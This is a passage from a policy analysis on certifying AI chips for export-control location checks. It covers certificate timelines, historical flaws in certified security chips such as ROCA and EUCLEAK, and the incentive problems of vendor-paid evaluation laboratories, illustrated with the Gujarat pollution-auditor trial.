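In June 2024, when the queue was at its longest, the programme began issuing interim validations, a faster route for modules that laboratories had submitted before 1 January 2024. Interim validations last two years instead of five. A laboratory had fully tested these modules, but according to NIST's *Caveats*, government reviewers checked the submissions only for completeness. atsec, which sells FIPS testing, described the result as "reduced assurance". The programme stopped accepting interim submissions after 1 December 2024.

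NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* credits the interim option with greatly speeding up the processing of submissions, but Lawlor thought that the 2024 measures had not shortened timelines much. Both could be right, because the interim option cleared the queue partly by postponing work. A vendor with an interim certificate must file another report to get the full five years, and government reviewers then have to examine it.

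Interim modules appear on the same active list as fully reviewed ones, so a foreign official who checked only whether a certificate was active could miss the difference. If the vendor files the follow-up report in time, the interim certificate stays active until the government finishes reviewing that report, even if the review runs past the two-year limit.

A location rule with a fixed starting date could create a similar queue for chip certification, and governments would then be tempted to waive their own review to keep chips on sale. If they did, the Dutch officials relying on an American certificate would have no government check on a laboratory they have never dealt with. If allied governments want to allow interim certificates, they should agree beforehand on how to mark them and whether the other states must accept them.

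### When certificates expire

A full FIPS 140-3 validation lasts five years. Common Criteria certificates recognised under the CCRA have had the same limit since a July 2017 decision. After five years, the certificate moves to an archive on the Common Criteria website unless the certification body has extended it.

A five-year validity period suits some of a certificate's claims better than others. If a chip computes signatures correctly in 2026, the same chip running the same firmware will do so in 2031. But a laboratory's judgement that an expert would need several months to extract the key depends on the attack tools and techniques available at the time, and these improve. A government that relies on tamper resistance might reasonably want a new vulnerability analysis after two or three years.

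Algorithms can also become outdated before the certificate expires. US agencies are moving to cryptography that should withstand quantum computers, and CyberScoop reports that older methods such as RSA are due for formal deprecation by 2030. A FIPS certificate issued in late 2026 would normally run until late 2031. If a chip's hardware can only produce an older kind of signature, a firmware update can't change that, and the chip's location replies may become unacceptable while its certificate is still valid.

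#### The end of FIPS 140-2

A certificate can also lapse because the standard it was issued under has been retired. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list on 22 September 2026, regardless of when they were issued. A module certified in September 2023 therefore had three years instead of five.

These products did not change that day, and NIST did not declare them unsafe. US and Canadian agencies may keep using them in existing systems but not in new ones. Revocation is much stricter, because agencies may not use a revoked module at all. Losing active status still matters commercially, because US agencies must treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted.

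A location law would need a similar distinction. If Dutch law required an active certificate, every chip already in the firm's Malaysian data centre could become unlawful on the day a standard was retired. Exempting installed chips forever would give smugglers a reason to prefer the oldest models. Lawmakers could instead let installed chips stay in use for a fixed period, and shorten that period if someone found a practical attack.

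### Patches and certified versions

Firmware changes much faster than certificates expire, and a FIPS certificate from NIST covers only the validated version. If Nvidia fixed a security flaw inside the certified boundary, a data centre would have to choose between installing the fix and staying certified. For location checks, keeping the flawed version would be worse, because a smuggler could exploit the flaw the vendor had just made public.

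Suppose a vendor changes the certified firmware every *m* months, and each new version takes *v* months to certify. The newest version is then certified for this share of the time:

1 − *v* / *m*

If certification takes longer than the interval between updates (*v* > *m*), each version is replaced before it is certified. With one update a year and a six-month certification process, the latest firmware would be certified half the time. If certification took the 348 days that NIST measured, the latest firmware would be certified for only about 17 days a year. With quarterly updates, even a four-month process would be too slow.

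Software vendors already release new versions while earlier ones are still being evaluated. In February 2026, version 1.0.0 of the Go module was still waiting for the government's comments when version 1.26.0 shipped. On 11 July, the list of modules in process included the original version of Amazon's AWS-LC library and version 4. By 30 November neither was listed, and reviewers were examining version 5. Google's BoringCrypto library appeared four times on the November list, at three different stages.

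Some changes don't need the full process. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) treats full and update submissions separately from other kinds, and Lawlor advises vendors to plan from the start how they will handle vulnerabilities discovered during the five years. He also recommends the smallest usable boundary. On an AI chip, this could mean certifying only the block that holds the key and signs replies. Nvidia could then update the rest of the firmware without touching the certified part, so the certificate would last longer, though it would cover less of the chip.

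Governments can also separate the duty to patch from the duty to certify. A location rule could require operators to install security fixes immediately and let the old certificate count for, say, six months while the laboratory examined the new version. During that period, the server that checks attestations would have to accept the fingerprints of both the old and new firmware. An ally would need to know about this arrangement, or its own server might reject an untampered chip for running the patched version.

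### A new chip every year

Nvidia now releases a new generation of data-centre chips roughly once a year. If a laboratory needs two to four months and the government stages take three to eight, certification takes five months to a year from the start of testing. A vendor that started only when the chip went on sale might get its certificate just as the next generation arrived. Starting with early samples could bring the certificate forward, but the laboratory would have to repeat some tests if the final chip differed.

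A late certificate is still useful for export controls. The H100's validation should last until 2031. By then most buyers will have moved on to newer chips, but smugglers may still be selling H100s second-hand.

These figures suggest that an evaluation could just about fit within the one-year deadline in the pending Chip Security Act if the vendor uses an existing standard, has its documents ready and avoids the long laboratory stage that delayed the H100. There would not be time to write a new Common Criteria profile first. The database group was the quickest to get from a full draft to a finished profile, but its work still took about 44 months in all.

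## Certified chips later found to be flawed

A chip can leak its signing key even when it has a current certificate for the exact firmware it runs. Since 2017, researchers have found serious flaws in several families of certified security chips. These chips are much simpler than an AI processor, but they do the same job as its security block.

The table summarises five cases. The counts for the first four come from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the public record of Common Criteria certificates. The count for the fifth, EUCLEAK, comes from *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024).

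| Flaw | Product | Certificates held | Years unnoticed | Certificates affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon's RSA library, in smart cards and TPMs | Common Criteria EAL5+ (smart-card chips) and EAL4+ (TPMs); FIPS 140-2 | At least 5 | 16, plus 119 possible |
| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect smart card | Common Criteria; FIPS 140-2 | About 7 from the card's certificate | 2, plus 32 possible |
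| TPM-FAIL (2019) | An STMicroelectronics TPM | Common Criteria; FIPS 140-2 | About 1 from the certificate the researchers cited | 6 |
| Titan (2021) | NXP chips, including the one in Google's Titan security key | Common Criteria | About 10 | 11, plus 15 possible |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon's ECDSA library, in smart cards, TPMs and YubiKeys | Common Criteria, up to EAL6+ | 14 | About 80 |

The "possible" certificates refer to an affected one, but some of those products may not use the faulty part.

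### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

An RSA key pair comes from two large secret prime numbers. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied a software library that chose primes with a hidden structure, which made them much easier to guess. An attacker who knew only the public key could calculate the private one. *ROCA*, by CRoCS, the Czech university group that found the flaw, reports that it had been present since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 and EAL5+ certificates. SecurityWeek put the number of affected products in the millions.

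The weak keys produced valid signatures, so they would have passed a test that only checked signatures. But their structure was detectable in the statistics of the public keys, and a laboratory could have found it by generating a large batch of keys and examining them together.

A flaw like ROCA in an AI chip would defeat the location check without anyone opening a chip. A smuggler who obtained the public keys in a chip registry could calculate the private keys and answer the check on behalf of any chip. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) points out that the ROCA attack took little skill and few resources.

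Estonia's electronic identity card used an affected chip. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider sent all EU members a memo about the flaw. The memo named two products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card contained a different certified chip with the same library, so the memo did not alert the Estonian government. It learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later followed the references between certificates, starting from the two products in the memo, and found more than a hundred others, but not Estonia's. They could link Estonia's chip to those products only by searching for the library's version number.

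By November 2017, state officials had found no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Roche's list of Infineon certificates shows that Germany's BSI issued new certificates for four TPM lines that year, apparently for repaired firmware.

### Minerva, TPM-FAIL and Titan

Minerva and TPM-FAIL both exploited small differences in how long a chip took to sign. The time depended on the secret number used for each ECDSA signature, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could work out the private key.

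In the Minerva case, the card's developers built it on a certified cryptographic toolbox from Atmel. The toolbox had a secure set of functions and a fast set, and its security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against this kind of measurement. The developers probably used the fast ones by mistake. The toolbox therefore worked as certified, but the card, which had its own certificate, did not keep its key secret.

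The TPM-FAIL researchers named one affected Common Criteria certificate. Janovsky and colleagues searched for the chip's name and firmware versions and found six. In the other cases, they also found more certificates than the original researchers had, though they admit that searching is easier when one knows what to look for.

The attack on the Titan key used electromagnetic emissions instead of timing and required about ten hours with the device. Its discoverers could not easily study the key, so they used public certification reports to find smart cards with similar chips. The reports therefore helped attackers as well as buyers, but without them nobody outside the companies could have listed the other products at risk.

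Outsiders cannot easily tell how the certification bodies responded to these three flaws. The public listings give the date a certificate ended but not the reason, so a withdrawal usually looks the same as an ordinary expiry. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that certification bodies state the reason, partly because the vendor has an interest in not disclosing it.

### EUCLEAK

Roche, who tests security chips for the French company NinjaLab, found that Infineon's ECDSA code also leaked timing information, which an attacker could read from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack requires a few minutes of physical access, about €10,000 of equipment, and then up to a day of calculation. A smuggler who owned the chip would already have physical access, and could easily afford the equipment if each chip sold for tens of thousands of dollars.

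The EUCLEAK flaw went undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. These included vulnerability analysis at level 4 for TPMs and level 5 for the other chips. An AI chip's attestation key would need analysis at the same levels, so EUCLEAK is the closest precedent for the failure of a certified location check.

In April 2024, Roche told Infineon, the German and French certification bodies, and the makers of two affected products about the flaw. Infineon had a working patch by late July, and Roche published his findings on 3 September. BSI then certified patched software for three TPMs, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. One of these certificates dates from 2 October, less than six months after Roche's warning. BSI's public notice (2024) describes the new software as including "optimizations and bugfixes", so a foreign official who read only the notice would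 not learn that the previous version could leak its key.

Ten days after Roche published a vulnerability in Infineon's cryptographic library, BSI (2024) issued an EAL6+ certificate for a family of Infineon smart-card chips with three optional versions of that library. *EUCLEAK*, a conference presentation (Roche, 2025), lists two of the three versions as vulnerable and the third as patched. Another certificate from BSI (2024), dated 28 October, also includes two vulnerable versions and a patched one. The presentation shows twelve new certificates for Infineon products by March 2025 and marks nine of them as including a vulnerable library.

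BSI may still have considered the old versions unsafe for some uses, because its certificates are valid only if customers follow the conditions in the report. But if two products contained the same certified chip, one could be vulnerable and the other not. Dutch officials would have to ask the vendor which library version it had installed and then check the conditions for that version.

BSI told heise online that updates could fix some products, while others might need "risk management". Roche notes that in most cases nobody can replace the library on a chip already in use. However, BSI concluded that the German identity card was not vulnerable.

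*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce Roche's attack, after a request in late 2024. Attacks tend to become easier once specialists have practised them, so chips with the old library may be at greater risk now than when Roche published.

### Why the evaluators missed them

Evaluators take the security target's assumptions as given. Janovsky and colleagues cite, as a warning, a Norwegian certificate for a network camera that assumed attackers could not connect anything to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, where most buyers would expect an attack. A security target for an AI chip could similarly assume that the data centre's staff were honest, and the evaluation would then not cover staff who smuggle chips.

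EUCLEAK had a different cause, because the leaking code was inside the boundary. The code used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard procedure that specialists had regarded as safe from this kind of measurement because nobody had published an attack on it. Infineon had also disguised the secret number with a random factor, but the factor was too short. Evaluators working through the known attacks would have had no particular reason to try this one. Developing the attack took Roche two years, with long breaks, and at one point he abandoned the project.

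Even a diligent laboratory has far less time than that for an evaluation. The YubiKey also went through CSPN, the French fixed-time evaluation, which takes a few weeks. That would hardly have been enough time to find a new attack on the chip inside.

Laboratories also rely on each other's earlier work. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory checks that the new product uses the underlying chip as instructed but does not examine the chip again, so any flaw in the chip carries over. Roche first worked out Infineon's code on a smart card from the Chinese company Feitian. Norway's certification body had certified that card, or a closely related one, at EAL5+ in 2018, and the chip inside had a German certificate. The Norwegian certificate therefore depended on the quality of a chip evaluation supervised by Germany.

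The figure of 80 evaluations also exaggerates how often anyone looked for the flaw. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

With a 2% chance each, the result would be about 20%. So either the flaw was extremely hard to find or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is at least partly right, because many of the evaluations were re-certifications. Both of BSI's smart-card certificates from autumn 2024 reused results from the previous round, and the same laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, evaluated those chips and the patched TPM. According to Janovsky and colleagues, repeat evaluations usually go to the same laboratory because the evidence is confidential. Even leaving aside laboratories' commercial incentives, the same people using the same methods are unlikely to find what they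 missed the first time.

ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's RSA code, and EUCLEAK, a flaw in its ECDSA code, affected the same chips. BSI's certificates for one widely used Infineon chip covered version 1.02.013 of both the RSA and the ECDSA code. The discovery of ROCA in 2017 was a good reason to re-examine Infineon's cryptography, but the ECDSA flaw remained for another seven years.

### The sec-certs studies

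A few famous cases are weak evidence of how often certified products fail. For a broader view, Janovsky and colleagues downloaded the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, along with more than 10,000 documents. Their software converted the documents to text and searched it for certificate numbers, assurance levels, algorithms and other details.

The software then looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of publicly reported flaws. The database labels affected products by vendor, name and version. The software accepted a match if the vendor was identical, the version agreed and the names were similar enough. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

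The software found matching labels for only 684 certificates, about 13% of the total. Of these, 362 had at least one reported vulnerability. Researchers or vendors disclosed 59% of the vulnerabilities after certification. The other 41% were already public. A vendor might have patched those before the evaluation, but certification documents generally don't record which patches a product includes. In one case, three vulnerabilities were public before certification, but the vendor didn't fix them until three years after it.

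#### Assurance level and later flaws

If deeper evaluation works, products with higher assurance levels should have fewer and milder flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which run from −1 (higher levels always go with fewer or milder flaws) to +1 (the reverse), with 0 meaning no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
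| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis level | −0.08 | −0.34 |

A higher EAL had practically no relationship with the number of reported flaws, but the flaws in higher-level products tended to be less severe. The correlations with severity, −0.28 and −0.34, account for only about 8% and 12% of the variation in the severity rankings, so the researchers overstate the relationship when they call it strong. The severity result also leaves out every product without a reported flaw, because those products have no average severity.

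These correlations exclude smart cards, the products most like an AI chip's security block. The smart-card industry rarely reports flaws to the database, and the software could match only two distinct vulnerabilities, ROCA and Titan, to 23 smart-card certificates. The study is therefore modest evidence that stricter evaluation goes with less severe flaws in products such as network equipment and operating systems, but it is not evidence about chips that must withstand attacks by their owners.

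#### What the database leaves out

Products that attract more researchers accumulate more reported flaws, even if they are no less secure. A popular operating system may have hundreds of reported flaws because thousands of people examine it, while an obscure product may have none because nobody has looked. Roche chose the Feitian card partly because it was cheap and easy to buy. He did not test passports, and says a small company would find it hard to attack government products. The lack of published attacks on passports is therefore weak evidence that they are secure.

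The same would be true of AI chips for some time. Independent researchers can afford to ruin a few smart cards in testing, but they can hardly afford to ruin a few H100s. Smugglers and intelligence services can, and they have no reason to publish what they find. A lack of published flaws would be stronger evidence that the chips are secure if vendors or governments supplied chips to outside researchers and let them publish their findings.

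The matching also treats the whole product as certified, even if a flaw lies in a part that the laboratory never examined. It can also fail when record-keeping changes. In 2026, sec-certs recorded two smart-card products with new French certificates under the EU scheme, both tested at vulnerability analysis level 5. The records list no vulnerabilities and no references to other products, but they give both certificates the same identifier, so the software has probably misread the EU's new numbering. One of the products is a passport application that depends on a card platform from another company or division, yet its record doesn't refer to that platform.

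### How certified products depend on one another

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) traced dependencies among 5,394 certified products. They drew a link whenever one product's documents mentioned another's certificate number, which gave 2,712 links. A mention can mean that one product contains the other, or only that it replaces an older version. Two researchers classified 400 links by hand, and a machine-learning model trained on half of them classified the rest, with an error rate of about 10%.

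About 62% of smart cards reuse a component from another certified product or share one with it, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. The certificate with the most dependent products was for an Infineon chip with the ROCA-vulnerable library. 77 other products used that chip directly or through an intermediate product. In November 2023, 23% of smart cards with valid certificates relied on just ten components, all of them chips.

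A flaw will not necessarily spread through a link, because the new product may not use the faulty function. The researchers therefore examined 15 clusters of related products by hand and found that in 69% of the links to the most relied-on product, the other product contained it whole. They left out the largest cluster, which had 707 products and was too big to check. The estimate is reasonable for the smaller clusters but provides little information about the largest, where a flaw could do the most damage.

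Active products also typically kept relying on a component's certificate for more than a year after it was archived. Germany and the Netherlands require the oldest certificate in a composite product to be reassessed every 18 months. Only 1% of Dutch composite smart-card certificates broke this rule, compared with 23% of German ones, although some reassessments may not have been public. Two certification bodies with equal standing under a recognition agreement can therefore differ considerably in how strictly they apply the same rule.

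The same could happen with AI chips if Nvidia reused one security controller across several products. An undetected flaw in the controller would then affect all of them.

### One missed flaw, many states

Under mutual recognition, a flaw missed by one laboratory can reach every state that accepts its certificate. Suppose each laboratory has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If three states test the chip independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If two of them instead accept the third's certificate, the chance that the flaw goes undetected in all three states is 30%.

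This is a serious drawback of recognition, but it is smaller than calculated. The three laboratories would probably use the same list of attacks and accept the same certificate for the security block. If the flaw were in that block, three evaluations might be little better than one. EUCLEAK suggests that repeating an evaluation is worth much less than having a new examiner study the shared component with different methods. Refusing recognition also wouldn't keep the flaw out of a country, since all three states would probably be buying the same chips.

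The evidence that evaluation at least removes the easy faults is mixed. The most common weaknesses in the sec-certs data were buffer overflows and poor input checking, which are among the most familiar software mistakes and are also common in open-source projects. ROCA was not hard to exploit either. But exploiting EUCLEAK required a specialist, custom software and physical access, and Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the alternative was worse. This evidence doesn't show how many faults laboratories found and vendors fixed before certification, because those findings are confidential.

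Evaluation laboratories have access to source code, so they can also make checks that outsiders cannot. Infineon offered Roche a patched TPM to test, but he declined because he could not properly verify the repair without the code, and he left that to the laboratories.

Certification also provides a way to report flaws and withdraw certificates. BSI requires certificate holders to report vulnerabilities immediately, and Roche knew which government agencies to warn. But the Estonian case shows that a warning can reach the right government and still fail if it doesn't name the shared component. Janovsky and colleagues report that some vendors have responded to a flaw by narrowing what the certificate covers instead of repairing the product. If a vendor did this with a location check, a state that recognised the new certificate could find that it no longer covered the function the state's law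 required.

Withdrawing a certificate does not fix the chips already installed. If the faulty code cannot be updated, governments would have to choose between replacing expensive processors and accepting signatures that a smuggler might be able to forge.

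## Evidence on laboratories paid by the companies they test

A laboratory can miss a flaw because nobody has thought of the attack yet, as with EUCLEAK, or because finding it would hurt the laboratory's business. Under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a vendor may take its next chip to another laboratory if the first one is strict.

Mutual recognition lets a chip maker apply for a Common Criteria certificate in any of the 18 countries that issue them, so it can look for a lenient certification body as well as a lenient laboratory. If one country's standards fall, the other members still have to decide what to do with its certificates.

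None of this requires a bribe or a false report. The evaluators may simply spend less time on the attacks most likely to succeed.

### A laboratory's calculation

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a chip leaks its key under a difficult attack. The laboratory expects to earn a profit of *R* from this vendor over the next few years, and reporting the flaw adds *a* to the chance that the vendor will leave. If the laboratory keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that somebody finds out, in which case it loses its licence, at a cost of *L*. Keeping quiet pays if

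*a* × *R* > *q* × *L*

Suppose *R* is $1 million, *L* is $10 million and *q* is 2%, so that staying silent about a flaw has an expected cost of $200,000. If the country has only one other laboratory, with a long waiting list, the vendor is unlikely to leave. With *a* at 10%, reporting the flaw has an expected cost of $100,000, so the laboratory does better to report it. If the vendor can instead use laboratories in 18 countries, *a* might rise to 50%. For the same laboratory with the same staff, reporting the flaw would then have an expected cost of $500,000, making silence the less costly choice.

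A laboratory would no longer profit from staying silent about a flaw if the chance of discovery, *q*, rose above 5%. A government could achieve that by having a second examiner recheck one evaluation in five. If that examiner found the flaw half the time, *q* would be at least 10%, and staying silent would cost the laboratory an expected $1 million.

These figures are invented, and for a real chip the penalty would probably deter less than they suggest. The EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. For a business that discounts the future at 10% a year, losing $10 million in 14 years is like losing $2.6 million today. A laboratory that missed a new kind of attack could also argue, often correctly, that any competent evaluator would have missed it.

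### What security engineers have seen

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who helped found the economics of security, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technical measures do. He wrote in his textbook, *Security Engineering*, that incentives are the most critical part of the environment in which people set a security policy, but often fall outside the formal assurance process. Evaluators using the Common Criteria method, for instance, score an attacker's time and equipment but not their own commercial position.

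Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, warned makers of industrial control systems who were considering certification that it can easily become "security theatre". Moore's lecture slides, *Economics*, describe "test-shopping" as a result of vendors paying for Common Criteria evaluations. These are expert judgements, but neither source measures how often laboratories have been lenient with clients.

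The best-documented case concerns the terminals where shoppers enter their card PINs. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the Ingenico i3300, which its sellers advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The protection profile for such terminals required them to resist or detect a device that taps the PIN. A criminal could defeat the i3300 by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The terminal also had a rear compartment large enough to hide the tapping device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

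The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and were refused the certification report. A licensed laboratory had done the work, but no government certification body had reviewed it. APACS, the British banks' association, ran its own approval scheme and called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference that shopkeepers were unlikely to notice.

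This was a serious failure, since the attack took no special skill. But it is weak evidence about properly certified products, because the government never carried out its review. The case is better evidence for keeping that review and for publishing the laboratory's name, since a laboratory that outsiders cannot identify has little reputation to lose.

Murdoch and colleagues also report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business as a result. This is the most direct testimony that vendors shop around, but the laboratories have an interest in blaming their losses on their own integrity, and the researchers do not say how many complained or how much work they lost.

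A vendor can also get an easy evaluation from a strict laboratory by choosing what to submit. IBM's 4758 security module had a FIPS 140 certificate at Level 4, the highest, but the evaluation did not cover the software that enforced the banks' rules for handling keys. An attacker could use that software to extract the keys without defeating the tamper protection. An honest laboratory can't prevent this if the vendor decides what the evaluation covers.

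Under the Orange Book, the US National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for moving to commercial laboratories. But they suggest that where people other than the system's owner must rely on a certificate, manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory or the level of certification. Location checks fit that description closely, because the governments relying on the certificate neither own the chips nor pay for the tests.

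#### A thin record of punishment

There is little public evidence about sanctions against laboratories. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a laboratory had lost its licence. The three were well informed, but as outsiders they may have missed cases, and their statement does not cover temporary suspensions or laboratories that left the business quietly. Laboratories may also have done nothing to deserve losing a licence. The United Kingdom chose to leave the list of issuing countries for lack of demand, so its departure is not an example of a sanction against a national scheme.

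In the example, *q* is the laboratory managers' own estimate. If they have never heard of a competitor losing its licence, they may reasonably put it close to zero.

### Paid judgement in other markets

Like chip laboratories, credit rating agencies sell an expert opinion rather than a measurement. Most are paid by the company whose debt they rate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This matches the laboratory example's prediction for a rise in *R*, but the companies were not assigned at random, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

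Auditors of US federal grants apparently became more lenient after the government exempted smaller grants from auditing, which left them with fewer clients. In *Contagious Deregulation*, Kalmenovitz finds that the exemption unintentionally weakened oversight of the larger grants that still required audits. He estimates that it nearly doubled the costs that discourage an auditor from issuing a negative opinion. The estimate depends on his economic model, but the finding is a useful warning for a chip rule, because laboratories might hire staff to meet a rush of evaluations when the rule took effect and then have to compete for much less work.

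Website seals are a less exact comparison. Moore cites Benjamin Edelman's finding that 5.4% of sites certified by TRUSTe, a privacy-seal company, distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. A disreputable site has more to gain from a seal, so the worst sites may have been the most eager to apply. A law requiring every exported AI chip to have a certificate would prevent this self-selection. But vendors could still choose among laboratories, and the vendor with the weakest chip would have the most to gain from a lenient laboratory.

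### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants were chosen, paid and checked.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure the plant's emissions and send a report to the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed members with suitable degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

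Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

#### The new rules

The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half at random for the new rules, which ran for two years:

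- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

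Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### What changed

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance but not implausibly low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

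The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This result matters most for chip certification because it means the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had reason to worry about an accurate report because the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the study.

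The trial cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors are well paid but nobody checks them, a plant can offer them a side payment. If the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. A government that adopted only the cheapest of these changes should not expect an 80% improvement.

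### From smokestacks to chips

The trial is good evidence that the rules for choosing, paying and checking examiners can change what they report. It also suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough, since Gujarat had all three when nearly a third of its auditors' readings were false.

We can infer little about chip laboratories from the 80% figure. Gujarat's auditors competed to sell reports for less than the cost of the work, and the regulator hardly read them. A Common Criteria laboratory has to persuade a certification body that knows the subject. Outright fabrication is probably less common there, and the harder problem is an evaluator who stops looking for vulnerabilities a little early.

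Re-checking a chip evaluation is also much harder than re-checking a pollution reading, which a second team can repeat within days and compare with the first. Repeating a vulnerability analysis could take months and cost as much as the original, and two honest teams might reach different conclusions because one thought of a better attack. The accuracy bonus would also be difficult to copy because nobody knows the true number of flaws in a chip.

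Planted flaws would be one way around this. Duflo and colleagues mention Rahman's theoretical proposal for a contract in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered re-checks a good substitute in Gujarat, but planted flaws may work better for chips. A certification body could arrange for a vendor to submit a sample with a known weakness, such as a signing circuit whose timing leaks the key, and see whether the laboratory finds it. This would expose a laboratory that had skipped the standard tests, though it would not show whether the laboratory could find unknown attacks.

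#### Too few laboratories to choose from

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of examiners. In the trial's first year, the sample included 42 working audit firms. Almost certainly, far fewer laboratories could physically attack a leading-edge AI processor, because the work requires expensive equipment for opening the package and probing very small circuits, and people who know how to use it. This is an inference, but Lawlor's figure of 23 accredited laboratories for all FIPS testing worldwide makes a large number unlikely.

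A scarcity of laboratories has mixed effects on capture. A vendor can't credibly threaten to leave if there is nowhere else to go, which lowers *a* in the example. But a company as large as Nvidia might provide much of a specialised laboratory's income, which raises *R*. Scarcity also makes it harder to punish a laboratory. If only three could do the work, suspending one would remove a third of the capacity, and vendors and governments in a hurry would have reason to oppose it. Any second opinion would have to come from a direct competitor of the first laboratory, and the vendor might be reluctant to show that competitor its design files.

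### Accreditation, licensing and review

The CCRA relies on three safeguards. Under its Annex B, a laboratory normally needs accreditation from a nationally recognised body, and the certification body must then license it, monitor its evaluations and review its reports. Annex C requires the certification body to be impartial and to have permanent staff free from the influence of anyone with a commercial interest in the result. Neither annex changes who chooses or pays the laboratory.

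Accreditation and licensing mostly test competence. Sweden's rules, for example, require a laboratory to show that it can apply the Common Criteria correctly, consistently and in line with principles that include impartiality (FMV's *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities*). This helps exclude laboratories that do not know how to attack a chip. But a laboratory can show impartiality more easily in a licensing exercise than in an evaluation for its largest client, when reporting a flaw might lose it future contracts.

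Review by the certification body is the strongest of the three, because the reviewer doesn't depend on the vendor's repeat business and can refuse the certificate. A good reviewer will notice a missing test or an attack rating that makes no sense. But if the evaluators stopped a measurement after 10,000 signatures when 100,000 would have revealed the key, their report may still look thorough.

Governments also have their own interests, and a certification body may want to support its country's laboratories or a domestic chip maker that needs a certificate quickly. Other CCRA members might detect this favouritism in a periodic assessment, but only if the state agrees to be assessed.

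The conflict of interest is needlessly worse when a FIPS laboratory also sells preparation help to the vendors it tests. US law restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the public companies they audit, and a chip scheme could adopt a similar restriction without needing new laboratories.

### The proposal for export auditors

The same question arises for auditors who would check where chips are after export. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* summarises an IAPS proposal for private, for-profit auditors to do much of this work. Importers of certain goods, including AI chips, would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would make random visits to data centres, count the servers, inspect a few closely and report suspected violations to BIS. These auditors would not replace a laboratory, because they would not evaluate a chip's design.

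BIS needs the help. According to Grunewald, only one officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the agency makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial rules | Common Criteria laboratory | Proposed export auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | Random assignment | The vendor | The importer |
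| Who pays | The plant | Central pool, at a fixed rate | The vendor | The importer |
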